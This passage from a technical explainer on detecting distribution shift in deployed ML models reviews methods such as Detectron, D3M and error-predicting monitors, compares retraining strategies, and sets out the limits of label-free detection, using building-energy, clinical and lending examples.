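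3. Remove the cases on which the two classifiers now differ, and train another classifier to contradict the deployed one on the rest. Continue until there are five new classifiers or no cases left. The *disagreement rate* is the share of the 50 cases removed.
4. Do the same with 100 batches of 50 unseen cases from the original source. Raise an alarm if the new batch's disagreement rate exceeds 95% of theirs.

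The fourth step is necessary because a flexible classifier can learn to contradict some predictions even on familiar data. Contradiction is therefore a warning sign only if it has become easier. The engineer can complete this step before deployment, since it uses only old data.

A second version of Detectron averages the class probabilities from all the classifiers and computes the *entropy* of the averages, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread across the classes. It then compares the entropies for the new cases with those for the old ones. Unlike a count of contradictions, the entropy can change when a classifier becomes nearly undecided but keeps the same answer.

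Detectron assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has not changed, and that the new classifiers generalise much as the deployed one does. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that it may miss harmful shifts if the training data constrain that type of classifier too little. They built it for classification and left numerical predictions, such as energy use, to future work.

### D3M

Detectron needs the original training data for as long as the model is in use, and has to train several classifiers for each new batch. A hospital may not be allowed to keep patient records for that purpose, and a small device may lack the computing power. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed D3M, short for disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring, to avoid both requirements. It has three stages:

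1. **Train.** Build the deployed model as a neural network whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The model's prediction is the class with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibrate.** Draw a batch of familiar cases that the model did not train on. Sample 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from the last layer, and find the one that differs from the model's own predictions on the largest share of cases. Record that share, and repeat with 1,000 batches.
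3. **Deploy.** Calculate the same maximum for each batch of new cases. Raise an alarm if it is at least as high as, for example, the 90th percentile of the recorded values.

Suppose that with batches of 50, the set of predictions that disagreed most with the model did so on fewer than 15 cases in 90% of the calibration rounds. A new batch would raise an alarm if some set disagreed with the model on 20 cases. None of this requires outcomes, and the third stage requires no training data or further training.

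Varying only the last layer takes less computation, but most of the resulting alternatives resemble the model's own predictions. To add variety, Nguyen and colleagues choose each class at random according to its probability, and they can also flatten the probabilities first. With too much flattening, D3M raises an alarm for every batch, familiar or not, so it needs careful tuning before use.

### Detection rates with 50 cases

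Both research groups used the same three tests, and in each one the deployed model is less accurate on the new data. UCI Heart contains patient records. Two groups of patients serve as familiar data, and two groups from other hospitals serve as new data. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of photographs collected to match an older set, CIFAR-10, as closely as possible. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue, some of it cancerous, and the new images come from a hospital that did not contribute to the training data. The table shows the share of 50-case batches that triggered an alarm.

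| Method | UCI Heart | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Detectron, entropy | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Black-box shift detection | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Domain classifier | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.59 |

The disagreement methods have the clearest advantage on CIFAR-10.1, where the new photographs look almost the same as the old ones and the tests of inputs and outputs detected almost nothing. They also need fewer cases. With ten images from Camelyon17, Detectron detected the shift 97% of the time, compared with 16% for black-box detection. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) adopted Detectron because it performs well with fewer than 100 cases and needs little tuning. On UCI Heart, however, a plain domain classifier did nearly as well as the best version of Detectron with 50 cases.

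The comparison is biased in D3M's favor. Nguyen and colleagues allowed D3M a 10% false alarm rate, but their figures for the other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly because they gave high detection rates, and counted only training runs in which false alarms stayed below 10%. Their table leaves out the entropy version of Detectron, which beat D3M on all three datasets.

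D3M's results also varied a lot between training runs. On UCI Heart, the average detection rate of 0.69 had a standard deviation of 0.33 over ten runs. A hospital that trains its model once might get a monitor that catches nearly every bad batch or one that catches a third of them. Larger batches mostly solve this problem. With 200 cases per batch, the average detection rate was at least 0.99 on every dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.01 or less. A busy hospital collects 200 cases quickly, but a building that produces one reading a day would need more than six months.

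These tests don't address the main objection to input monitoring, which is that it can raise alarms at harmless shifts. Every shift in the tests was harmful, so a method that raised an alarm at any change would have scored perfectly.

### A harmless shift in seven hospitals

Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran a further test on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days, using about 900 features such as laboratory results, vital signs and diagnoses. The researchers trained it on older records and applied it to each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its accuracy hardly fell, so any alarm would have been false. D3M raised few false alarms, fewer than the methods they compared it with.

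A monitor that never raised an alarm would have passed that test too. But a second experiment used a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures that included patients over 85, whose death rate was almost ten times as high. Accuracy fell as the share of older patients grew, and D3M raised the alarm about as reliably as competing methods. Together, the two results are better evidence than the benchmarks that D3M can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. The age shift was an easy case, though, since checking the patients' ages would have revealed it.

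The theory behind D3M offers less support than it appears to. Nguyen and colleagues set out to prove that, under certain conditions, the deployed model makes more errors exactly when some other accurate model disagrees with it more. The proof works in one direction. Suppose the true relationship stays the same and is among the candidate models. If the deployed model's error rate rises, that candidate must disagree with it more often than before.

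The other half is needed to show that disagreement implies harm. It requires the probability of disagreement to rise by at least 2κ, where κ is an upper limit on how much the shift can change the probability of any event. Disagreement between two models is itself an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ, and the condition can never hold once the inputs have shifted. The guarantee of few false alarms doesn't show that disagreement implies harm either, because it defines a harmless shift as one that produces no extra disagreement.

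*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a false alarm. A perfect classifier gets every case right, including those from a new region. Another classifier fits the training data just as well but gives different answers in the new region, so a disagreement test raises an alarm. The same could happen in the office building if an engineer had only winter data but worked out the correct slope of 20 kWh from the chiller's specifications. The model would be right in July, but models with the other slopes would still give different predictions.

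### Predicting the model's errors

Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict how large the first model's errors will be. This can be easier than correcting the errors, because the second model doesn't have to predict whether the first model's output is too high or too low. For example, a building model might predict well on most days but badly above 30°C, because its training data included few such days. The second model only has to learn that errors tend to be large on hot days. If a heatwave then makes such days common, the monitor can raise an alarm before any meter reading arrives.

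The second model is usually inaccurate, so Amoukou and colleagues use it only to sort cases into high-error and low-error groups:

1. Train the second model on cases with known outcomes that the first model did not train on.
2. On further cases with known outcomes, choose one threshold for true errors and one for predicted errors. At most 20% of the cases flagged as high-error may really be low-error. Among the pairs of thresholds that meet this limit, choose the one that flags the largest share of the true high errors.
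3. In use, keep track of the share of cases flagged. Subtract the share that were wrongly flagged in step 2, and compute an anytime-valid lower limit for the result.
4. Raise an alarm when this lower limit exceeds an upper limit on the share of correctly flagged cases in step 2, plus any tolerance.

The last two steps adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful changes, with predicted errors in place of real ones.

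In tests on housing, bicycle-hire, credit and health data, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors. The monitor still detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A monitor that averaged the predicted errors directly, without the thresholds, detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. The two monitors' figures are not strictly comparable, because Amoukou and colleagues judged each monitor against a version of itself that used the true errors, and the two versions counted different shifts as harmful.

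A test on American census data used a single definition of harm. For each state, a model was trained on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied to other states and to years up to 2018. The monitor detected 48% of the shifts that raised the model's error rate, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 1% of those shifts. Some of the shifts the monitor missed may have been changes in the relationship between the inputs and income, since people with the same education and occupation can earn different amounts in different states.

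Amoukou and colleagues also compared their monitor with Detectron on the health data. With 2,000 or more new cases, Detectron detected at least 96% of harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Their monitor detected between 40% and 74% of them, with at most 4% of its alarms false. The choice between them depends on whether a missed failure or a needless investigation is worse. But Detectron's figures may be unrepresentative. On batches of 100 cases that contained no shift, it raised an alarm 66% of the time, although its calibration should hold that rate to about 5%. The reference data may not have matched the new data even before the shift.

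The limit on false alarms in Amoukou and colleagues' method rests on the assumption that low-error cases wrongly flagged as high-error are no more common in use than they were in step 2. In their experiments, this held only about half the time. When it failed, the excess was often less than one percentage point, which would rarely matter with a tolerance of several points. But without outcomes, a user cannot measure the excess and so cannot tell when it has become large.

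A relationship change can make the monitor fail even when this assumption holds. The second model learns where the first model made errors in the past. If it was trained on data from the office building before the chiller retrofit, it would still predict a small error for a 28°C day after the retrofit, when the actual error had grown to 67 kWh.

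## Updating the model without waiting for an alarm

The usual response to an alarm is to refit the model to newer data, so a grid operator who refits every month anyway may have little use for a detector. Refitting also handles changes that are hard to detect. In mild weather a detector may take months to flag the chiller retrofit, but a model refitted to readings from after the retrofit reflects the change even if nobody has noticed it. Refitting still requires outcomes, so the operator has to wait for those readings to arrive.

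### How much of the past to keep

Suppose the record for the office building includes 90 warm days from before the retrofit and 30 from after it, with similar temperatures. Refitting to all 120 days gives a slope of (90 × 20 + 30 × 13.3) ÷ 120, or 18.3 kWh per degree. At 28°C the model predicts 683 kWh, which is still 50 kWh too high. Refitting to the last 30 days alone gives the correct slope of 13.3, apart from random scatter.

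The short window causes trouble later. By the end of March, the last 30 days contain no cooling, so the refitted model leaves it out. On an unusual 28°C day in April, it would be wrong by 133 kWh, twice the error of a model last updated before the retrofit. A full-year window would cover every season, but data from the old chiller would take a year to drop out of it.

The best choice also depends on the kind of model. *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues, 2024) tested models that detect unusual behaviour in web traffic and computer servers. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of reports that were correct. On 67 series of Yahoo traffic, a neural network scored 0.37 without updates, 0.42 when refitted weekly to the full history, and 0.46 when refitted to a sliding window. The score of a method that analyses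 the frequencies in a series fell from 0.25 without updates to 0.19 with the sliding window, probably because a shorter record contains less information about the series' cycles.

### On a schedule or after an alarm

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues also compared refitting on a schedule with refitting only after an alarm. Their detector compares features of recent data, such as the variance, with those of earlier data. With a sliding window, the network scored 0.46 when refitted weekly and 0.41 when refitted only after alarms. On the server data, the scores were 0.37 when refitted daily and 0.36 when refitted only after alarms. The researchers suggest that the detector missed some of the changes.

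The gap was wider in *When to Retrain* (2026), which used artificial data with changes at known points. After an abrupt change, accuracy averaged 0.703 with scheduled retraining, 0.618 when a rise in errors triggered retraining, and 0.614 when ADWIN triggered it. For gradual changes, accuracy was 0.712 with the schedule and 0.552 with ADWIN. A schedule limits how out of date the model can become, whereas a detector that misses a change leaves the old model in place indefinitely. When old conditions kept returning, both kinds of alarm did slightly better than the schedule, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

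Other evidence favours detectors, mostly because they reduce how often a model is retrained. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) forecast the load on computer systems and used the same type of detector as Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues. Alarm-triggered retraining happened about half as often as monthly retraining and gave a lower error on half of the series. The two approaches were therefore roughly equal in accuracy, although the monthly schedule was substantially more accurate for one machine.

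A badly chosen detector may not even save energy. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025), one detector never raised an alarm on data from Alibaba, so the model was no more accurate than one that was never retrained and used slightly more energy. On data from Google, two detectors raised alarms so often that they used more energy than a fixed schedule. For each of the three datasets, at least one setup with a detector saved energy without losing accuracy, but a user would have to know in advance which one to choose.

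Scheduled retraining can be wasteful too. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (Zanotti, 2025) tested ten "global" models, each trained on all the series in a dataset at once, using 28,298 daily series of Walmart sales and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. Retraining less often reduced computing costs and kept the forecasts about as accurate. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) puts the saving at up to 75% and finds that continuous retraining isn't needed to keep forecasts stable from one update to the next. A global model gains little from new data on any one product because it learns from thousands. These results are therefore a poor guide to a model of a single office building after a retrofit, which can learn about a new chiller only from that building's new data.

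Another option falls between retraining on a schedule and retraining whenever a detector finds a change. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that retraining may not help even when a change has been detected. Its method learns from past errors which patterns tended to precede a loss of accuracy, and uses those patterns to decide when to retrain.

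### Thirty-five heating and ventilation devices

Derzsi and colleagues tested alarm-triggered retraining on 17 air-handling units, 12 boilers and 6 heat exchangers in 14 German buildings, half of them schools. They trained a model for each device on data from 2021, then used it through 2022 to predict temperatures or valve positions a day ahead. After an alarm, they replaced the model with one trained from scratch on the data since the previous alarm, with a minimum of 28 days. They then ignored alarms for seven days.

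The experiments combined three learning algorithms with four detectors: ADWIN, DDM, KSWIN and EDDM, a variant of DDM that tracks the time between errors instead of their rate. The table shows the percentage by which retraining reduced the error, compared with a model that was never updated. A negative figure means the error grew. The three figures in each cell are for a neural network with default settings, a tuned neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

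| Detector | Air-handling units | Boilers | Heat exchangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 14.5, 15.6, 26.5 | −26.9, −2.1, 6.4 | 32.2, 35.3, 27.9 |
| DDM | 11.7, 10.1, −10.6 | −22.5, −1.5, 8.0 | 33.7, 34.5, 27.3 |
| EDDM | −54.9, −54.5, −75.1 | −37.3, −7.1, −2.7 | 33.7, 35.6, 15.9 |
| KSWIN | 7.0, 8.8, 9.6 | −30.9, −7.1, −4.1 | 30.9, 29.9, 9.4 |

Retraining reduced the error on heat exchangers in every combination, by up to 35.58%. On boilers, it increased the error in ten of twelve combinations. With EDDM and a random forest, it increased the error on air-handling units by 75.13%. The abstract reports "improvements of 6.44 to 35.58 %", which leaves out the 14 of 36 combinations where retraining increased the error.

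The boiler models had the least to gain from retraining, because they were already fairly accurate after a full year of training. Retraining replaced a model trained on a whole heating season with one that might have been trained on only four weeks of data. A boiler model retrained in September on the previous month's data has almost no basis for predicting January. Derzsi and colleagues likewise suggest that retraining can be counterproductive when the first model already captures the essential patterns. They attribute EDDM's results to poorly timed alarms.

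They also conclude that the timing of retraining matters more than its frequency. The evidence for this is weak, because they compared the detectors only with models that were never retrained, not with models retrained on a fixed schedule. On the air-handling units, ADWIN and KSWIN typically used 14 models in the year. Retraining every 28 days would also give 14, counting the original. If the 28-day minimum also set the shortest gap between retrainings, these detectors were raising alarms about as often as the rules allowed, and retraining every four weeks without a detector might have worked as well.

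### Daily retraining at two university buildings

In *Analysis of the Integration of Drift Detection Methods in Learning Algorithms*, Mariano-Hernández, Hernández-Callejo and colleagues (2022) did include a schedule. They forecast the hourly electricity use of two buildings at the University of Valladolid in Spain, training on 2016 to 2018 and testing on 2019. The second building's consumption had fallen every year because of efficiency improvements and new solar panels. The table shows the average percentage error for two of their four algorithms, with the first building's figure before the second's.

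| When they retrained | Retrainings in the year | Random forest | Convolutional neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 9.23, 19.47 | 9.40, 16.97 |
| After an ADWIN alarm | 10, 15 | 8.95, 17.61 | 12.51, 21.49 |
| After a KSWIN alarm | 111, 108 | 8.53, 16.44 | 12.35, 19.67 |
| Every day | 365 | 8.46, 16.14 | 10.93, 18.89 |

For the random forest, daily retraining worked best, and KSWIN came close while retraining less than a third as often. Mariano-Hernández and colleagues cite this as a reason not to assume that a model needs daily updates. But KSWIN raised 108 alarms in a year, or one every three or four days, and the building cannot have changed noticeably that often. KSWIN was probably acting as an irregular retraining schedule. Retraining twice a week without a detector might have given the same result, but the study did not test that.

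The first few retrainings also helped the most. At the second building, ADWIN's 15 retrainings produced more than half the improvement that daily retraining did.

The convolutional network got worse with every method of retraining, which Mariano-Hernández and colleagues attribute to the small amount of new data in each update. They rebuilt the random forest from scratch each time, but updated only the last two layers of the network to save time. A schedule that suits one algorithm can make another worse, even on the same building.

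### Learning continually without losing the seasons

*Continual learning* updates an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. The main danger is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it adapts to new data. One defence, elastic weight consolidation, estimates which of the network's weights mattered most for earlier data and penalises changes to them. Another, gradient episodic memory, stores some old examples and blocks updates that would make the network worse on them.

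Raisch and colleagues compared such methods for predicting room temperature over the next hour in simulated houses. They began with a network pretrained on 450 other simulated houses, fine-tuned it on the first data from each new house, and then updated it every month or two. Their own method, Seasonal Memory Learning, adds last year's data from the same season to each update. For example, an update at the end of January uses data from the January just finished and from December, January and February of the previous winter. The model is therefore trained on last February's data just before it has to predict this February's temperatures, and the amount of data per update stays constant as the record grows.

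In the largest test, Raisch and colleagues simulated 40 houses for seven years. Each had a 70% chance of a retrofit and up to three changes in occupancy, at random dates. Seasonal Memory Learning had an average error of 0.106°C, which was 34.9% lower than the 0.163°C error of a model that was not updated after its initial fine-tuning. In a separate test on eight houses that did not change for five years, the error was 28.1% lower.

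The model that was never updated was a weak baseline because it was trained on only the first month or two of each house's data. Much of the improvement must therefore come from learning about the rest of the year, which would explain why the gain was large even when nothing changed. The difference between 34.9% and 28.1% also doesn't isolate the benefit of updating after a change, because the two tests used different houses, lengths of time and update intervals. In absolute terms, the improvement in the larger test was less than 0.06°C.

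Comparing the updated models tells us more about forgetting. In the fifth year without changes, a model updated with only the newest month had an error about 17% higher than Seasonal Memory Learning. It still did better than the model that was never updated, and Raisch and colleagues conclude that catastrophic forgetting is not a major concern for houses. Their general model may have helped, since it had already learned about all seasons from other houses.

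Keeping all the data was about as accurate as Seasonal Memory Learning when nothing changed, but training took longer with each update. It also slowed the response to a retrofit, partly because the researchers trained on 70% of the record and used the other 30% to choose the best version of the model. If the split follows the order of time, as their explanation implies, data from after a retrofit at 27 months would not enter the training portion for nearly a year.

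### Supplying the date of a known event

An owner who replaces a chiller knows when it happened, and Raisch and colleagues also tested a method that uses such knowledge. At each update, the method starts again from the general model and fine-tunes it on all the house's data, except data from before a known event. After a retrofit, it was more accurate than an otherwise identical method that kept the old data, particularly in winter, and it needed less computing.

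Across the 40 houses, however, the variant had an error of 0.109°C, slightly higher than that of Seasonal Memory Learning, which ignored the dates of the events. In the first year after a retrofit, about three-quarters of the data in each monthly update of Seasonal Memory Learning would come from before the retrofit. Its lower error despite this suggests that discarding old data hurts accuracy, even when the date is exactly right. The variant also restarted from the general model every time, and that model's weaker performance on well-insulated houses may have held it back.

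An engineer can often use the date without discarding anything. In the office building, the retrofit changed only the cooling slope, so the old readings remain good evidence about the base load. The model can include a term for the event:

daily use = 500 + (20 − c × after) × max(0, temperature − 18)

where "after" is 0 before the retrofit and 1 from then on. Refitting this model to the whole record estimates c, the reduction in the slope, at about 6.7 kWh per degree once there have been enough warm days. A log of retrofits, tenancies and meter replacements is a cheap source of such inputs, although it covers only the events that somebody knew about and wrote down.

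### Forecasters that adapt from recent data

Some newer forecasters don't need refitting. Their developers train a large network once on many different series. The user includes recent readings in the input, and the network adapts its predictions to them without changing the numbers it learned in training. This is *in-context learning*, the same ability that lets a language model pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt.

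Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, studied what such a network should do when the process may have changed at an unknown date. The best strategy, if the assumptions about the data are right, is to consider every possible date and average the results:

prediction = sum over possible dates of [probability of the date × prediction from data since that date]

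On a 28°C day soon after the retrofit, a forecaster that gave 60% probability to a recent change and 40% to no change would predict 0.6 × 633 + 0.4 × 700, or about 660 kWh. As more readings arrive, the probability of the true date rises and the prediction approaches 633. Dudley and colleagues proved that a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, can approximate this weighted average as closely as desired. The network they constructed for the proof grows with the number of possible dates, which falls to one when the exact date is known.

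They then trained transformers on artificial sequences of 30 observations, generated by a formula that changed partway through. Some networks were given the exact date of the change in advance, some were given it only after the change, some were given a range of possible dates, and some were given nothing. When the formula changed, the errors of the networks without the exact date in advance rose to almost ten times the level expected from a forecaster with no data. Networks given the date after the change recovered one step later, but those never given the date needed several more observations to recover. Networks given the date in advance did better even before the change, because the other networks' forecasts already allowed for a possible change.

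The benefit also appeared in real data. Dudley and colleagues gave a pretrained model records of infectious diseases in Thailand around government policy changes between 1980 and 2021. Adding each observation's distance in time from the policy change cut the error by about 25% for forecasts that started shortly before the change and extended past it. The advantage shrank as the model received data from after the change. Supplying the dates of US Federal Reserve announcements also lowered the error in forecasts of an interest rate and a share index.

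In the disease test, the model also received examples of other policy changes and the expected direction of the effect, a rise or a fall. A building forecaster would need similar information, such as records from other buildings with new chillers, to predict the effect of a retrofit before any readings show it. The retrofit date is enough to establish that the old slope no longer holds, but not to estimate the new one.

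### Learning from faulty readings

A model that adapts quickly to real changes will also adapt quickly to faulty data. Suppose the office meter sticks at zero for seven days in a cool month, and an automatic refit uses the last 30 days. The estimated base load falls from 500 to 383 kWh, and after the meter is repaired, the model predicts 117 kWh too little every day until the bad readings leave the window.

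In-context forecasters have the same weakness. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) added faults to the recent history supplied to 21 forecasting models, then scored the forecasts against the undamaged future values. Brief spikes and broken links between variables had little effect. Other faults made the history appear to enter a new regime, with readings missing around the transition, or spread an error from one sensor to other variables. With these faults included, the average squared error of the pretrained model TimesFM rose from 0.5 to 163, while that of an LSTM, an older type of network trained on each dataset, rose from 0.73 to 0.78.

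Zhao and colleagues call the pretrained models fragile. That is fair when sensors are faulty, but the tests don't show that the models handle real changes badly, because every apparent change was false and the right response was to ignore it. Even the simplest method, which repeats the latest value, had an average error of about 130 with the faults. After a real retrofit, the right response would be to follow the recent readings, and a model that barely reacts to them could do worst. The readings alone may not be enough to tell whether the building or the meter has changed, so somebody may have to check.

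### What a silent update can hide

The strongest reason to keep a detector is that a change may need a response other than a new model. Suppose a fault later lowers the new chiller's efficiency from 4.8 back to 3.2, so that use on a 28°C day rises from 633 to 700 kWh. A model refitted every month soon learns to predict 700, and its errors return to normal. The owner then pays for an extra 67 kWh on every such day, and nobody calls an engineer. Raisch and colleagues mention fault detection as one of the uses of building models, but a model that has learned the fault can't help detect it. Refitting is also unsuitable for measuring savings, which requires a fixed baseline model.

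Automatic updating also removes the step where a person decides what to do. When the Mayo Clinic's feed of medical histories failed, a scheduled refit could have trained the model to treat missing histories as normal. An alarm would have given the staff a reason to check the data before retraining the model.

An operator who updates the model can still check each new version by running it beside the old one and comparing the two on the next few weeks of outcomes before switching. This might have prevented some of the losses on the boilers in Derzsi and colleagues' study, where each new model replaced the old one immediately. The operator can also compare the fitted numbers from one refit to the next. If the cooling slope falls from 20 to 13.3, or rises back to 20, the refit has detected a change. Someone still has to decide how large a difference justifies calling the building's manager.

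## Whether a change can be recognised before outcomes arrive

Refitting a model requires outcomes, and in some fields these arrive long after the predictions. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), a disputed card payment can take 30 to 180 days to settle, and a loan 12 to 36 months. Solozobov argues that, apart from some known gaps, a lender can reliably detect a failing model during the wait by tracking its inputs and predictions. Pham and colleagues, who worked with the telecoms company Ericsson, consider those gaps too serious, so they pay experts to supply a few outcomes. Both sides accept that some changes cannot be detected without outcomes, but they disagree about how much that matters in practice.

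### The two-worlds argument

Imagine two worlds that are identical up to a certain date. After that date, the inputs follow the same pattern in both worlds, and both use the same frozen model, which nobody refits. In one world the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays as it was, and in the other it changes. In each world, a monitor without outcomes computes some number T from the inputs and predictions and raises an alarm if T passes a threshold. The argument then has three steps:

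1. The model is frozen, so its predictions depend only on the inputs. T therefore depends only on the inputs and on old data, which are the same in both worlds.
2. The inputs have the same probability distribution in both worlds, so T does too.
3. T therefore passes the threshold equally often in both worlds.

Some changes do not alter the distribution of the data available before outcomes arrive. A monitor that uses only these data and has a 5% false-alarm rate will detect such a change 5% of the time, the same as an alarm raised at random 5% of the time. More data or a different test statistic would not help. Loosening the threshold until the monitor detected half of all such changes would also make it raise a false alarm in half of all stable periods.

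The chiller retrofit fits this description. The weather and the predictions do not depend on which chiller is installed, so a summer of them contains no information about the retrofit. They would also contain no information about a fault that tripled the electricity used for cooling.

The argument also applies to monitors that use extra models, such as D3M and the error estimators, as long as nobody trains those models on new outcomes. If all the models are frozen, their disagreement is computed from the inputs alone, so it can't reveal a relationship change when the inputs look normal, although Solozobov suggests that disagreement between models might.

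Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy can be estimated without outcomes only if the old data, the new inputs and the analyst's assumptions together leave just one possible relationship between inputs and outcomes.

Suppose an illness causes a symptom in 90% of the people who have the illness, and 20% of healthy people also have the symptom. A model diagnoses the illness in everyone with the symptom. The share of patients with the symptom then rises from 34% to 55%. There may be an outbreak, in which more patients are ill but the illness causes the symptom as often as before. Or another clinic may have started referring patients with the symptom, who are as likely to be ill as earlier patients with the symptom.

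| | Before | Outbreak | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the symptom | 34% | 55% | 55% |
| Patients who are ill | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Wrong diagnoses | 18% | 15% | 27% |

The last two columns have the same inputs and predictions, so without outcomes a doctor cannot tell whether the model has become slightly better or much worse.

### Where the argument stops applying

The argument assumes that the inputs follow the same pattern in both worlds, but often they don't. If the office model also used indoor temperature, and the contractor reset the thermostats while installing the chiller, that input would shift and a monitor could detect it. But the monitor would be detecting the thermostat change, and would raise the same alarm if the old chiller were still running. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) states that input shifts and relationship changes typically occur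 together in practice. Pham and colleagues reply that nothing guarantees they will.

Recent outcomes can also be inputs, as they are in most load forecasting. If the office model used yesterday's consumption, the retrofit would affect its inputs a day later. But each reading would look ordinary by itself, so to notice the change, the analyst would have to compare yesterday's consumption with yesterday's temperature. That is close to calculating a prediction error, and it still requires waiting for the outcome. A building with only a monthly bill has no daily reading to use.

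Early signs of the outcome work in a similar way. Solozobov mentions that the payment company Stripe uses card payment disputes as an early sign that a fraud model is getting worse. A dispute depends on whether the payment was fraudulent, although it doesn't prove that it was.

Finally, the analyst can assume that the relationship between inputs and outcome changes only in certain ways, or not at all. If only the inputs shift, the analyst can estimate the new error by reweighting the old errors. For example, if hot days go from 10% of the record to 30%, each old error from a hot day counts three times as much. The method fails if the old record contains no hot days. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that methods for estimating performance without outcomes commonly assume an unchanged relationship. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both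 Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) relaxes this assumption somewhat and proves that an analyst can work out performance if only the outcome and a few of the inputs shift.

Garg and colleagues' own method uses the classifier's confidence in each prediction. If the classifier was wrong on 10% of old cases, they find the confidence level below which 10% of those cases fell. If 18% of new cases fall below that level, they estimate an error rate of 18%. On image and language data, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. They add that the method must fail for some kinds of shift. After a change like the chiller retrofit, the estimate would stay at 10%.

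These assumptions may be reasonable, but nobody can fully check them from the inputs. In the clinic, the doctor would need to know whether there was an outbreak, but can't determine this from the share of patients with the symptom.

### Insects in a trap and loans with reversed outcomes

In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) used eleven streams of real data to test seven detectors that use only the inputs. They could score the detectors directly on only one stream, because the other ten lacked known dates for their changes or had no stable periods in which to count false alarms. That stream recorded the wing beats of insects in a trap and had five abrupt changes at known points. The researchers who made the recordings had changed the temperature in the trap, which alters how fast the insects beat their wings.

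| Detector | Changes missed | Average delay (samples) | Average gap between false alarms (samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNDM | 0% | 146 | 4,927 |
| CSDDM | 0% | 220 | 2,328 |
| D3 | 60% | 92 | 20,664 |
| IBDD | 40% | 211 | 2,451 |
| OCDD | 20% | 340 | 3,348 |
| SPLL | 20% | 133 | 5,185 |
| UDetect | 20% | 248 | 1,446 |

D3 had the best overall score, which combines the three columns, although it missed three of the five changes. The figures also overstate the detectors' performance, because Lukats and colleagues tried many settings for each detector and the table gives the results for the settings that scored best on these same five changes.

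The results show that detectors without outcomes can find real changes that affect the inputs. They don't show how common such changes are, because the inputs were wing beats, which the temperature affected. Lukats and colleagues found few standard artificial streams suitable for their study, often because only the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes in them. They had to build two new ones in which the inputs changed as well.

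On all the streams, the accuracy of a classifier that started afresh after each alarm generally rose with the number of alarms, up to a point, whether or not the alarms were right. On one stream with 40 classes, repeating the previous answer was correct about 90% of the time. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue more generally in *The Window Dilemma* that better accuracy after an alarm doesn't show that the detector found a real change.

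Solozobov trained a model on 2008 loans from Lending Club, an American lender, and applied it to loans from 2009 to 2018, using a dataset of 1.37 million loans in all. Four measures tracked changes in the inputs, the predicted scores, the model's uncertainty and its confidence. In one version of the data, he left the inputs alone and reversed the recorded outcomes of some loans, from 3% in 2009 up to 25% from 2013 onwards. None of the four measures moved at all in any year. In another version, he added noise to three inputs, and the measures did move. Also reversing up to 20% of the outcomes made no further difference.

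This result was certain in advance because the measures don't use outcomes, which is why Solozobov calls it a structural verification. It confirms that no outcomes leaked into the software, but it isn't evidence about how often this happens with real loans. The unaltered data are more informative about daily use. Borrowers and lending standards changed so much after 2008 that all four measures were past their alarm thresholds every year from 2012. In 2013 the system was at its highest alarm level whether Solozobov had reversed a quarter of the outcomes or none.

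### What outcomes do not guarantee

A monitor that uses outcomes can also miss a change. Suppose a model is applied to equal numbers of men and women, and is wrong for 10% of the men and 20% of the women. If the two rates swap, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed for both groups, but the overall error rate is still 15%. By the two-worlds argument, a monitor that records only whether each prediction was wrong cannot detect the swap, because its records have the same distribution before and after.

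*Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) gives an exact condition for when changes escape detection by tests that, like PITMonitor, rank each new case's score among earlier scores and bet on the ranks. For independent data, a change is undetectable by every such test based on a given score if and only if the distribution of that score stays the same. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change that meets this condition. In its example, the forecaster is wrong about the process after the change, but her prediction ranges are still valid, so a user who needs only valid ranges would lose little by missing the change.

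In *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) show that no detector based on outcomes works for every kind of change, and that a model's loss does not always rise when the data change. They recommend adding input monitoring to outcome-based methods. An analyst who has outcomes can detect a change in how inputs relate to them, but still has to choose what to compute from the outcomes.

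### Correcting many guesses with a few outcomes

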